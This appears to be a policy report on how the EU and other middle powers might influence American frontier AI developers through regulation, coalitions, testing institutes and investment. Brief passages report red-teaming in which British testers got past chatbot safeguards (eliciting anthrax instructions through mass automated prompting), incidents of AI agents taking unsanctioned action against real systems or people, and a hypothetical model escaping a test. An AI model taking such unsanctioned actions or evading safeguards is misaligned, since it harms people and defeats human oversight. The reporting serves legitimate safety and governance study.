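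Algeria's kind of mediation is the least likely to be useful now, because American and Chinese leaders already talk to each other. Sweden's approach suits Europe better. It needs less political trust, since each side can check a measuring method for itself, and it can begin before there is an agreement to verify. The EU and Britain could work with American and Chinese scientists on ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used or whether a developer ran a promised test. But Sweden spent decades building its expertise in seismology, and diplomats may not have that long with frontier AI. Earthquake sensors also work from a distance, whereas AI checks would probably require letting inspectors near the chips.

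### A coalition of middle powers

Other proposals start from the idea of a third pole. Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or technology that cannot match the United States or China alone. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together so that others could not dictate terms to them. Carney has since attended two summits of the European Political Community, a forum for leaders from across Europe, although Canada is not a member. *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) connects this with closer ties between Canada and the EU.

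*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most ambitious proposals, a coalition of middle powers whose members would agree not to build AI far beyond human ability, check each other's compliance, and use joint trade restrictions to push the United States and China to join. A milder coalition would share test results, incident alerts and templates for safety reports without threatening anyone. The Paris Call is an early version of this.

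The next table lists what possible members could bring to either kind.

| Possible member | Main lever | Signed the Paris Call by 10 November? |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | a large market and legal powers over developers | no |
| Netherlands | ASML's chipmaking machines | yes |
| Japan | other chipmaking equipment and materials | yes |
| South Korea | memory chips for AI | no |
| Britain | experienced government testers | yes |
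| Canada | leading safety researchers | yes |

Leaving the EU market would cost a developer more if other countries applied the same rules and it had to leave them too. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections, which makes 15 per cent of its sales in the EU, would lose $2.4 billion a year by leaving. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea applied the same rules, they would cover 25 per cent of its sales, and leaving all five markets would cost it $4 billion a year.

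The threat only works if the members stay united. If each of the five independently had an 80 per cent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that all five would resist would be about 33 per cent. In practice their choices would affect one another, so one defection could lead to others, while a firm response by the EU might persuade the rest to stay. Washington could also offer a government early access to a model like Mythos as a reward for leaving the coalition.

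The coalition's strongest levers are also risky to use. Withholding memory chips or chipmaking machines would hurt Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies first. Many potential members depend on American military protection, as Europe does. China is also competing for some of the same countries. Roytburg describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that can download a strong Chinese model for free may see little reason to join a European-led group that asks it to accept stricter rules.

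A coalition that threatens trade restrictions therefore looks unlikely in the near future. Shared testing is more realistic because it costs little, gives Washington less to retaliate against and still has some value if a member leaves. A small country such as Sierra Leone could use evaluation results that it could not produce itself. However, if the coalition found that a model was dangerous, it could publish the finding but would have no joint means of stopping the model's release. The EU, which has not yet joined the coalition, could act on the finding under the AI Act, but only in its own market.

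## The argument that influence fades without frontier developers

If Europe can act on a dangerous model only in its own market, its influence depends on how much developers and their governments value that market. Several researchers expect them to value it less as AI advances. Together with worries about expertise and enforcement, their points form an argument:

1. To influence a frontier developer, a regulator must understand its models, control something it needs, and be able to penalise it.
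2. As capabilities advance, a regulator without frontier developers at home understands less, has less to offer and finds penalties harder to impose.
3. Europe's influence therefore fades.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for this conclusion. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the idea that middle powers can substantially influence American and Chinese development "untenable in the world as it is today". Negele and colleagues warn only that Europe's market power over AI may not last.

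The argument also assumes that a government with frontier developers at home would keep its influence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that as AI advances, every government could lose its ability to restrain the technology, including those that host the developers. If so, Europe's influence may still fade, but having a frontier developer like OpenAI in Europe would not prevent it.

### Whether regulators can keep up with the laboratories

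Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Negele and colleagues cite a count from 2022 in which a majority of the world's top AI researchers worked for American organisations, 12 per cent for Chinese ones, 8 per cent in continental Europe and 8 per cent in Britain. For jobs in advanced AI engineering, the EU has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy. The AI Office also has less money than its British counterpart, at €46 million against £100 million, according to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI?*

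The gap in knowledge may widen if developers use their own models to do AI research. Their staff would then work daily with methods and models that officials learn about months later, from a report. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers already understand too little about AI to secure access and computing power in time.

Britain is the best evidence that a government can buy expertise. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos before its rollout. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute also published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. No British-owned company builds frontier models, but Google DeepMind is based in London, so the institute can recruit from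 a pool of experts that Brussels lacks.

A regulator also needs less knowledge to check a developer's tests than to train a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that dependent states most need the ability to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain. Officials would not automatically gain this ability from having a developer nearby, since French officials do not know everything Mistral knows. Europe does have a shortage of expertise, but it could fix this with money more easily than the other problems the argument raises.

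### When European customers matter less

Zach Meyers rejects the idea that Europe needs its own technology giants to influence technology companies. In *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), published by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, he argues that important importers set the rules for cross-border trade. The EU buys about 30 per cent of the world's imported services, and Meta and Apple earned 22 and 24 per cent of their revenue in Europe. On this view, a lack of domestic giants may even strengthen Europe's influence, because Europeans buy more from foreign companies, which then have more to lose.

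Meyers adds that a digital company gains nothing by diverting its service from Europe to another market, because an extra user costs it almost nothing and it can serve everyone at once. But a frontier AI developer that is short of chips can take those that would serve Europeans and use them to serve Americans or build its next model.

The hypothetical developer from earlier sections shows how much this matters. It has $6 billion of annual sales in the EU and spends $3.6 billion serving those customers, mostly on computing. For simplicity, treat all of that cost as computing, and suppose the developer cannot buy more chips. The cost of leaving is then:

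European sales − (cost of serving Europe × value elsewhere of each dollar of computing)

| Value of a dollar of computing used elsewhere | Annual effect of leaving the EU |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | loses $2.4 billion |
| $1.25 | loses $1.5 billion |
| $1.50 | loses $0.6 billion |
| $1.67 | breaks even |
| $2.00 | gains $1.2 billion |

Europe loses its leverage over this developer once computing is worth about two-thirds more in other uses than it costs. That could happen if models became good enough at AI research for a company to gain more by running them in-house than by selling access. The developer would probably raise its prices first, and some Europeans would pay. It would also have less reason to serve Americans, so it would be an early warning if companies generally began to stop selling their best models.

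Europe could also lose leverage through slow growth. Negele and colleagues put the EU's share of world output at about 17 per cent. Suppose the EU economy grows by 2 per cent a year and a developer's sales follow output. In the earlier example, the maximum fine equals a year's European profit when the EU's share is 7.5 per cent. The share would fall to that level in about 32 years if the rest of the world grew by 5 per cent a year, and in about ten if it grew by 12 per cent. Leicht considers a growth gap of ten percentage points "existential" for middle powers.

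Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, describes a more extreme case. In it, American companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the United States ends up producing, for example, 99 per cent of world output. Forethought concludes that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait to bargain.

For now, developers need foreign customers more than ever. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief Chinese news item on the company's share offering. The company's large purchase commitments make that revenue hard to give up. Negele and colleagues cite estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, a sum that would be hard to recover from American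 customers alone.

Forethought also argues that the rest of the world might stay rich because AI creates value when people combine it with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Rapid progress could therefore make the European market more valuable for several years. The market's value as leverage would then drop quickly if AI research became the best use for chips.

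The US government may care less than the companies about lost sales. The Biden administration issued a framework, since revoked, that limited chip exports to 18 EU member states and controlled access to the parameters of closed models. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, argues that even a brief lead in AI can give an enormous advantage in cybersecurity. The same is true of some military and intelligence uses. A government that expects such an advantage from a model might give up billions in European revenue to keep it exclusive. But President Trump's AI Action Plan treats the spread of American AI abroad as a strategic interest.

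Safety also competes with other uses of Europe's leverage. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes that Europe use market access to make developers adopt open standards, so that European companies can switch between models and keep more of the profits. It says regulation should move away from safety. If the Commission can press only so many demands on American companies, a demand for easier switching may displace one for better testing.

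### Penalties, protection and speed

Leicht's main objection is about enforcement. He accepts that the code's safety and security chapter is a very effective tool for implementing the Act, but expects developers to avoid complying whenever a duty becomes burdensome. They can ask the US administration for help and use their own economic weight.

Leicht also thinks regulation from abroad works best while few people pay attention to it. Officials can then agree on details, and companies can build systems to comply, before politicians object. Europe's privacy law benefited from this lack of attention, but American politicians now watch European technology rules closely. He doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies either.

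The record neither confirms nor refutes this prediction. The US government opposed the code in April 2025, and most leading developers signed it anyway. But Leicht made the prediction in January 2026, before enforcement began, and the Commission has still not ordered any developer to do anything expensive. Trade threats have followed fines under the platform laws, which suggests he may be right about what would happen if it did.

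A government that controls its developers more closely could protect them from fines. It could also keep European inspectors out, as the June export order would have done. If the US government took over the most advanced work for military use, the developer would have no European sales to lose. The argument is strongest here because Europe cannot gain authority over an American company's headquarters by hiring experts or attracting customers.

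Developers also release new models faster than the Commission can complete a case. Anthropic replaced its strongest model twice between the summer's incidents and early December, when the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

More efficient training also weakens the AI Act's compute threshold. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would need only 10^25, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, in about two years at the slow rate or seven months at the fast one. Later models with the same abilities would escape that automatic presumption, although the Commission could still designate them.

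Penalties may come too late once a developer has trained a dangerous model. Training can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the trained model takes only a few, and Barnett thinks outsiders may never be able to verify that a company or government has deleted every copy. The United States would face the same difficulties, because its power to order an American company to switch off a model does not extend to a foreign thief who has a copy.

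### Privacy and platform rules

A rule-maker does not need leading domestic companies in every industry. Europe had no large social network or search engine of its own when it wrote its privacy law, or later when it wrote its two platform laws. American companies stayed in Europe, and several of the largest applied at least parts of the privacy law everywhere, as the Centre for European Reform notes. Other countries copied both the privacy law and the Digital Markets Act, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*.

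A company can solve a privacy problem for Europeans by changing its practices only in Europe, but a change limited to Europe does little about loss of control. If Facebook stops misusing Europeans' data, it has protected them, even if it changes nothing for Americans. But a model that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not its developer sells anything in France.

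Companies have also limited unpopular changes to Europe. After losing competition cases, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its media player or browser, and Google changed how it displayed shopping results, but only in the EU. Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether AI developers will do the same. Christoph argues that they can sell one model worldwide and reserve the full documentation for Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will in practice follow them everywhere. Both can be right, since a developer can release a safer model in a country without showing that country's regulator the test results.

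The Recursive, a news site, argues that Europe will not repeat its success with privacy in AI, because AI depends on chips, data centres and electricity, which no law can create. This dependence explains why Europe does not lead in AI, but it does not show that Europe cannot regulate the companies that do. Europe regulated Facebook on privacy without owning the data centres behind it. Scarce computing power weakens Europe's leverage only if companies have a better use for it than serving Europeans.

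### Aviation safety

In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the EU's aviation safety agency grounded the aircraft a day before the American regulator did. It then reviewed the design itself instead of relying on American approval. It let the plane fly again in January 2021, about two months after the United States, and Boeing agreed to further improve how the aircraft handled faulty sensors.

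Airbus helped Europe because officials who certify its aircraft had the knowledge to question the design of Boeing's 737 MAX, and because airlines had another supplier. But China, Singapore and Australia also grounded the MAX before the United States did, and none of them had a competing airliner in service. They only needed authority over their own airspace to stop the flights.

Changing the aircraft's design took more expertise. The regulators that worked most closely with the Americans on its return to service came from the EU, Canada and Brazil, all of which have aircraft makers. This supports the claim that expertise develops where an industry is based. Mistral does not yet do for Europe in AI what Airbus does in aviation, because it is too far behind the leading developers to give European officials experience of the strongest models or to replace those models for every customer.

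The comparison with aviation also overstates AI regulators' power. An aircraft needs approval before it carries passengers, but a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. Aircraft are also easier to track than models, and a thief can copy a model even if regulators have barred its use.

### Nuclear control

Ireland, a small state with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power stations, began pressing the United Nations in 1958 to stop the weapons from spreading. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject in 1961. The resolution helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted. Ireland became the first country to sign the treaty in 1968.

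But the two superpowers drafted much of the treaty, and they already wanted to keep other countries from building the bomb. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires them only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, while all other members must accept inspections. In 2017 Ireland and other states without nuclear weapons sought a complete ban. At the United Nations, 122 countries voted for a new treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

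This suggests that Europe can put an AI proposal on the agenda and succeed if Washington and Beijing want much the same thing. They might, for example, agree to keep models that help design biological weapons away from terrorists and other countries. Such a deal could restrict Mistral more than OpenAI. The precedent gives much less reason to think Europe could persuade either power to limit its own best models. Inspectors would also have a harder task than with nuclear programmes, which need rare materials and large plants, because a finished model is a computer file.

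### Why an outsider might still have influence

A regulator has less reason to be lenient when it has no national champions to protect. Meyers points out that the Commission has enforced competition law even when this frustrated powerful member states that wanted a stronger European industry. Europe's history with AI suggests that champions make regulators more lenient. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act, amid concern for Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. A European frontier developer might give the AI Office more expertise, but it might also give governments a reason to restrain the office.

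Governments that host frontier developers aren't always lenient with them, though. The United States hosts Anthropic and still blocked its best models in June. It acted out of concern for national security, and a government with that concern may be strict about who gets a model but relaxed about other risks. Europe's distance from the companies is most useful for examining what American officials are reluctant to examine, such as the safety of a model their own agencies rely on.

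Developers also want legal certainty. During the June dispute, Anthropic asked for a transparent process based on technical facts. The Recursive reports that Austria urged the EU to explore attracting the company to Europe. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A company that might have to bear such losses itself has good reason to want clear rules, and to be able to show a court that it followed them.

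But a company that wants clear rules does not necessarily want strict ones. Meta rejected the code partly because it thought the code created legal uncertainty. Companies that want certainty are more willing to follow rules that are not too burdensome, which probably helps Europe obtain reports and routine testing, but wanting certainty will not make a developer accept a recall.

Serious incidents may increase demand for outside oversight. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. They also cite a Chatham House study's prediction that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. The EU would then be unusually well prepared. It was the only one of the twenty jurisdictions without frontier developers that Schwab and colleagues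 studied to legally require developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that test models had power to act on their findings.

The events of 2026 support this reply only in part. The summer's incidents prompted the AI Office's first major inquiry and led developers to sign the Paris Call. But a government that fears a model may also respond with secrecy, as Washington did in June. After a disaster, the American public might demand an inspector without wanting a European one.

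### What would confirm or refute the argument

CFG describes five paths that AI might take, from a plateau, in which progress slows, to a takeoff, in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Europe's influence would probably last on a plateau, because rival models would become more alike and developers would have to compete for customers. Its influence would be most likely to collapse in a takeoff, when companies gain the most from using their models in-house and regulators have the least time to act.

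The table lists developments that would point one way or the other in the next few years.

| What to watch | Sign that influence is fading | Sign that it is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | the AI Office accepts developers' risk limits without testing models itself | its tests reveal a danger that the developer had missed or not reported |
| European market | developers launch their best models much later in the EU, or stop selling them to anyone | developers launch in the EU on the same day, and its share of their sales holds steady |
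| Penalties | the Commission drops a well-founded case after American threats | a developer changes a model worldwide after a Commission order |
| Speed | the Commission finishes cases only after the models concerned are obsolete | interim measures stop a dangerous release in time |

Some of these signs could have other causes. If the Commission takes another year over OpenAI and Anthropic, it may lack staff or nerve. A developer may delay a European launch because it is short of chips everywhere. Sales figures are harder to attribute to other causes, and Anthropic's share offering should make them easier to follow if the company reports European sales separately.

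A comparison with Washington would show whether the lack of frontier developers is the real cause. If American officials can make companies fix dangerous models while the same companies ignore the Commission, hosting the developers matters a great deal. If American officials fail too, Barnett's explanation is better, and Europe would gain little influence by building its own frontier developer.

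## What Europe could build to gain influence

A public team that tests AI companies' models costs tens of millions of euros a year, while a company that builds frontier models spends billions. Britain has had a testing team since 2023, and its record suggests how much influence skilled staff can gain without legal power.

### What British testers achieve by agreement

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. It tests models and advises the government but cannot order a company to do anything. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, while RAND puts it at £100 million. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In a 2026 parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had tested more than 30 models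 by April.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes some of the tests. In one, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until the testers sent it thousands of automated prompts. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Testers report such faults to the company, which tries to fix them. Another test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI complete it much faster. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

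British officials therefore learn things about new models that the developers have not published, and the developers sometimes strengthen their safeguards as a result. The institute has also influenced other governments. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year.

The institute knows less about how companies build their models. The Star reports that the institute receives no information about how the top models are trained. The institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their safeguards openly but keep their training methods secret.

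Good tests are also expensive. The institute warned in July that cheaper evaluations may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Even a generous budget can't fill gaps in the science. The institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

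### The limits of agreement

In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

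Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Washington reversed the decision in October (The Straits Times (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

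The institute's expertise gave companies a reason to cooperate, but Britain could not legally require it when Washington objected. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

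Close relations with developers can also cause conflicts of interest. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, was keeping that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government will depend on gifts from two companies whose models it tests.

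### What the AI Office would need to match it

The table compares the two bodies. It converts pounds at an assumed rate of €1.15.

| | UK AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on frontier safety | more than 100 technical staff | 38 |
| Funding | £66 million a year (about €76 million) | €46 million, for all its work |
| Access before release | by agreement | no routine access |
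| Power to demand access | none | yes, if the AI Act covers the model |
| Power to restrict a model | none | yes, in the EU |

The AI Office would need about 62 more technical staff to match the British institute. The Commission has requested 38 extra posts, which would be too few even if all of them went to the safety team. Hiring 62 people would cost about €16 million a year, assuming €250,000 per person including overheads. The office would also need money for computing and outside research. Copying the whole British institute would cost about €76 million a year, or 17 cents for each person in the EU.

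Recruiting staff may be harder than finding the money. Testers at the British institute can earn up to £145,000, and some have turned down packages worth millions to work there. But Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that British officials had left for OpenAI several times with two weeks' notice or less. The institute also recruits from the intelligence services and works with them on threats such as cyberattacks. The EU has no comparable intelligence service of its own, so the AI Office would need help from member states.

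Europe would probably need two or three years to match Britain's institute. Britain took about two and a half years to get from announcing it to testing Mythos, but the EU's AI Office already has staff, a scientific panel and legal powers.

### More public testing and safety research

CFG wants European governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay and to spend much more on safety science, including research into how models work internally, how people can control them, and how to train open-weight models so that users cannot easily remove their safeguards. CFG would use existing EU research funds, RAISE (a new EU initiative for AI in science) and a research coalition led by the British institute. It rates the spending on safety science as very urgent, politically feasible and fairly easy to carry out.

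Sceptics can answer that more experts would help little if companies or Washington withhold the models. This is a serious problem for Britain but a smaller one for the EU, which can fine a company for refusing access. Companies may still be less open with a regulator than with British testers. The Commission could put its testers in a separate body, but companies would still want to know what that body told the enforcement team.

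Legal power and expertise are more useful together. A larger testing team could tell the AI Office which questions to ask, recognise misleading answers and produce the evidence needed to restrict a model.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. CFG proposes a similar institution for AI, open from the start to Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It would look for more trustworthy ways of building general-purpose AI, develop safety methods that others could adopt, and apply AI to problems such as pandemics. A board of member governments would set its direction, and independent experts would guide decisions on research and deployment.

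CFG argues that Europe needs more independent knowledge of how the best-funded American and Chinese developers' models work because it is unlikely to match those developers. Leading companies follow similar research strategies, so a public laboratory could explore methods they neglect. If one of those methods made models safer at little cost, developers might adopt it without legal pressure.

The plan depends on scale, which CFG calls "non-negotiable". CFG expects the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so a laboratory with frontier-scale computing would probably need billions of euros a year. The laboratory might also open too late. CERN's largest accelerator took about 14 years from approval to first operation. A computing centre is quicker to build, but governments would still have to agree on a site, a budget and who may use the results. CFG accepts that safety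 research should use faster channels in the meantime.

A smaller laboratory could still do useful safety work, but it would be hard to justify as a separate institution if the AI Office and national institutes could do the same work sooner.

### A European frontier developer

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), written after the June export order, argues that Europe must do frontier research itself, beyond what its universities and start-ups do now. The council would reserve part of Europe's public computing power for this research, including machines such as Jupiter in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. It also wants public bodies to favour European suppliers. It suggests that American restrictions on foreign staff give Europe a chance to recruit them.

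A home-grown developer would make it harder for Washington to cut Europe off. It could also train future regulators, since, according to the council, France offers very few jobs in designing or evaluating frontier models. But it would give the AI Office no new authority over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Silicon Continent calls an attempt to catch up in frontier AI "a costly mistake". It cites European energy costs two to three times those in the United States and doubts that model developers will earn most of the profits from AI. Public computing would cover only part of the cost of catching up. In October Britain added £60 million to its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure in a little over a day.

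Another frontier developer might also intensify the race. CFG warns that companies and states competing to build AI with human-level abilities may cut corners on safety. A developer as far behind as Mistral puts little pressure on the leaders, but for the same reason it gives Europe little influence over them. If it caught up, its rivals would have more reason to hurry.

Europe would also have a reason to soften its rules, as three governments tried to do in 2023 out of concern for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Governments could help prevent this by making public money conditional on stricter testing and publication of the results, but a government that had invested billions would lose money by enforcing those conditions. The French council's position adds to this concern, because the council says there is far from a scientific consensus that advanced AI is too dangerous to share widely.

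### Hosting Anthropic

In late June, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting could mean a research office, a data centre or the company's headquarters, and these would differ greatly in cost and in their effect on European influence.

A data centre would give Europe the least influence. The French AI and Digital Council argues that computing on French soil might help in negotiations with the US government but would not stop it from switching off an American service. Moving the developer's headquarters to Europe would help more, but the US government would almost certainly resist. It could require a licence to move the models abroad, as it did in June for foreigners to use them.

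A large research office is more realistic and could bring some of Anthropic's internal work within reach of the AI Act and EU inspectors. But Anthropic could keep its most sensitive work in San Francisco to avoid this oversight. A government that had competed to attract the company might also be reluctant to support a case against it.

### Demanding interoperability instead of safety

Silicon Continent proposes that Europe should concentrate on using AI models quickly and well, and let others build them. Developers selling in Europe would have to provide standard connections, so that a business could change supplier without rebuilding its software. They would also have to let customers export the data used to adapt a model, and could not impose exclusive contracts. The proposal is based on an EU law that made banks open their payment systems to competitors.

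Critics doubt that Europe can earn much from AI without controlling the underlying models. But according to the article, Spotify and SAP built global businesses on other companies' platforms, and European industry could use its own data to build on foreign models in the same way. The French council objects that relying on foreign models leaves Europe at risk of being cut off again. Making it easier to switch between models would help if Washington blocked one developer, but much less if it blocked them all.

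Interoperability could have an unintended safety benefit. If hospitals and factories could switch to another model within days, a recall would disrupt them less and developers would have more reason to fear one.

The plan's case for dropping safety rules is weaker. Its main targets in the AI Act are mostly rules for particular uses of AI, such as in manufacturing and health care. Europe could therefore demand interoperability and still keep the Act's duties for frontier models, although American companies and officials would probably resist both.

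### Comparing the options

The costs and times below are rough estimates. The last four columns rate how much each option would add to Europe's present influence on each test.

| Option | Public cost | Time | Change what developers do | Find out what they are doing | Stop a dangerous model | Shape others' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger testing and research teams | tens of millions of euros a year | 2–3 years | some | much | some | some |
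| Joint laboratory | billions a year | 5 years or more | some, if its methods work | some | little | some |
| European frontier developer | probably tens of billions in all | 5 years or more | little | some | little | little |
| Research office for Anthropic | depends on incentives | 1–3 years | little | some | little | little |
| Interoperability rules | low, but companies would face costs | 2–4 years | little | none | some | some |

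Larger testing teams are the best value for safety. Only interoperability rules would cost less, and the teams would be ready fairly soon and would make the EU's existing powers more useful. A joint laboratory or a frontier developer might be worthwhile for scientific or economic reasons, but either would be an expensive way to learn what American companies are doing.

### What has money behind it

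Britain has committed the most new money to testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October, and £100 million for the biosecurity laboratory.

The extra posts for the EU's AI Office still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The joint laboratory, the hosting of Anthropic and the interoperability rules were apparently still only proposals in early December, and no European government is known to have financed a developer as large as the leading American ones. The EU has been quicker to fund the use of AI. According to CFG, the EU's Apply AI strategy is mobilising €1 billion to speed up adoption in industry and public services, enough to run a testing institute the size of Britain's for about 13 years.
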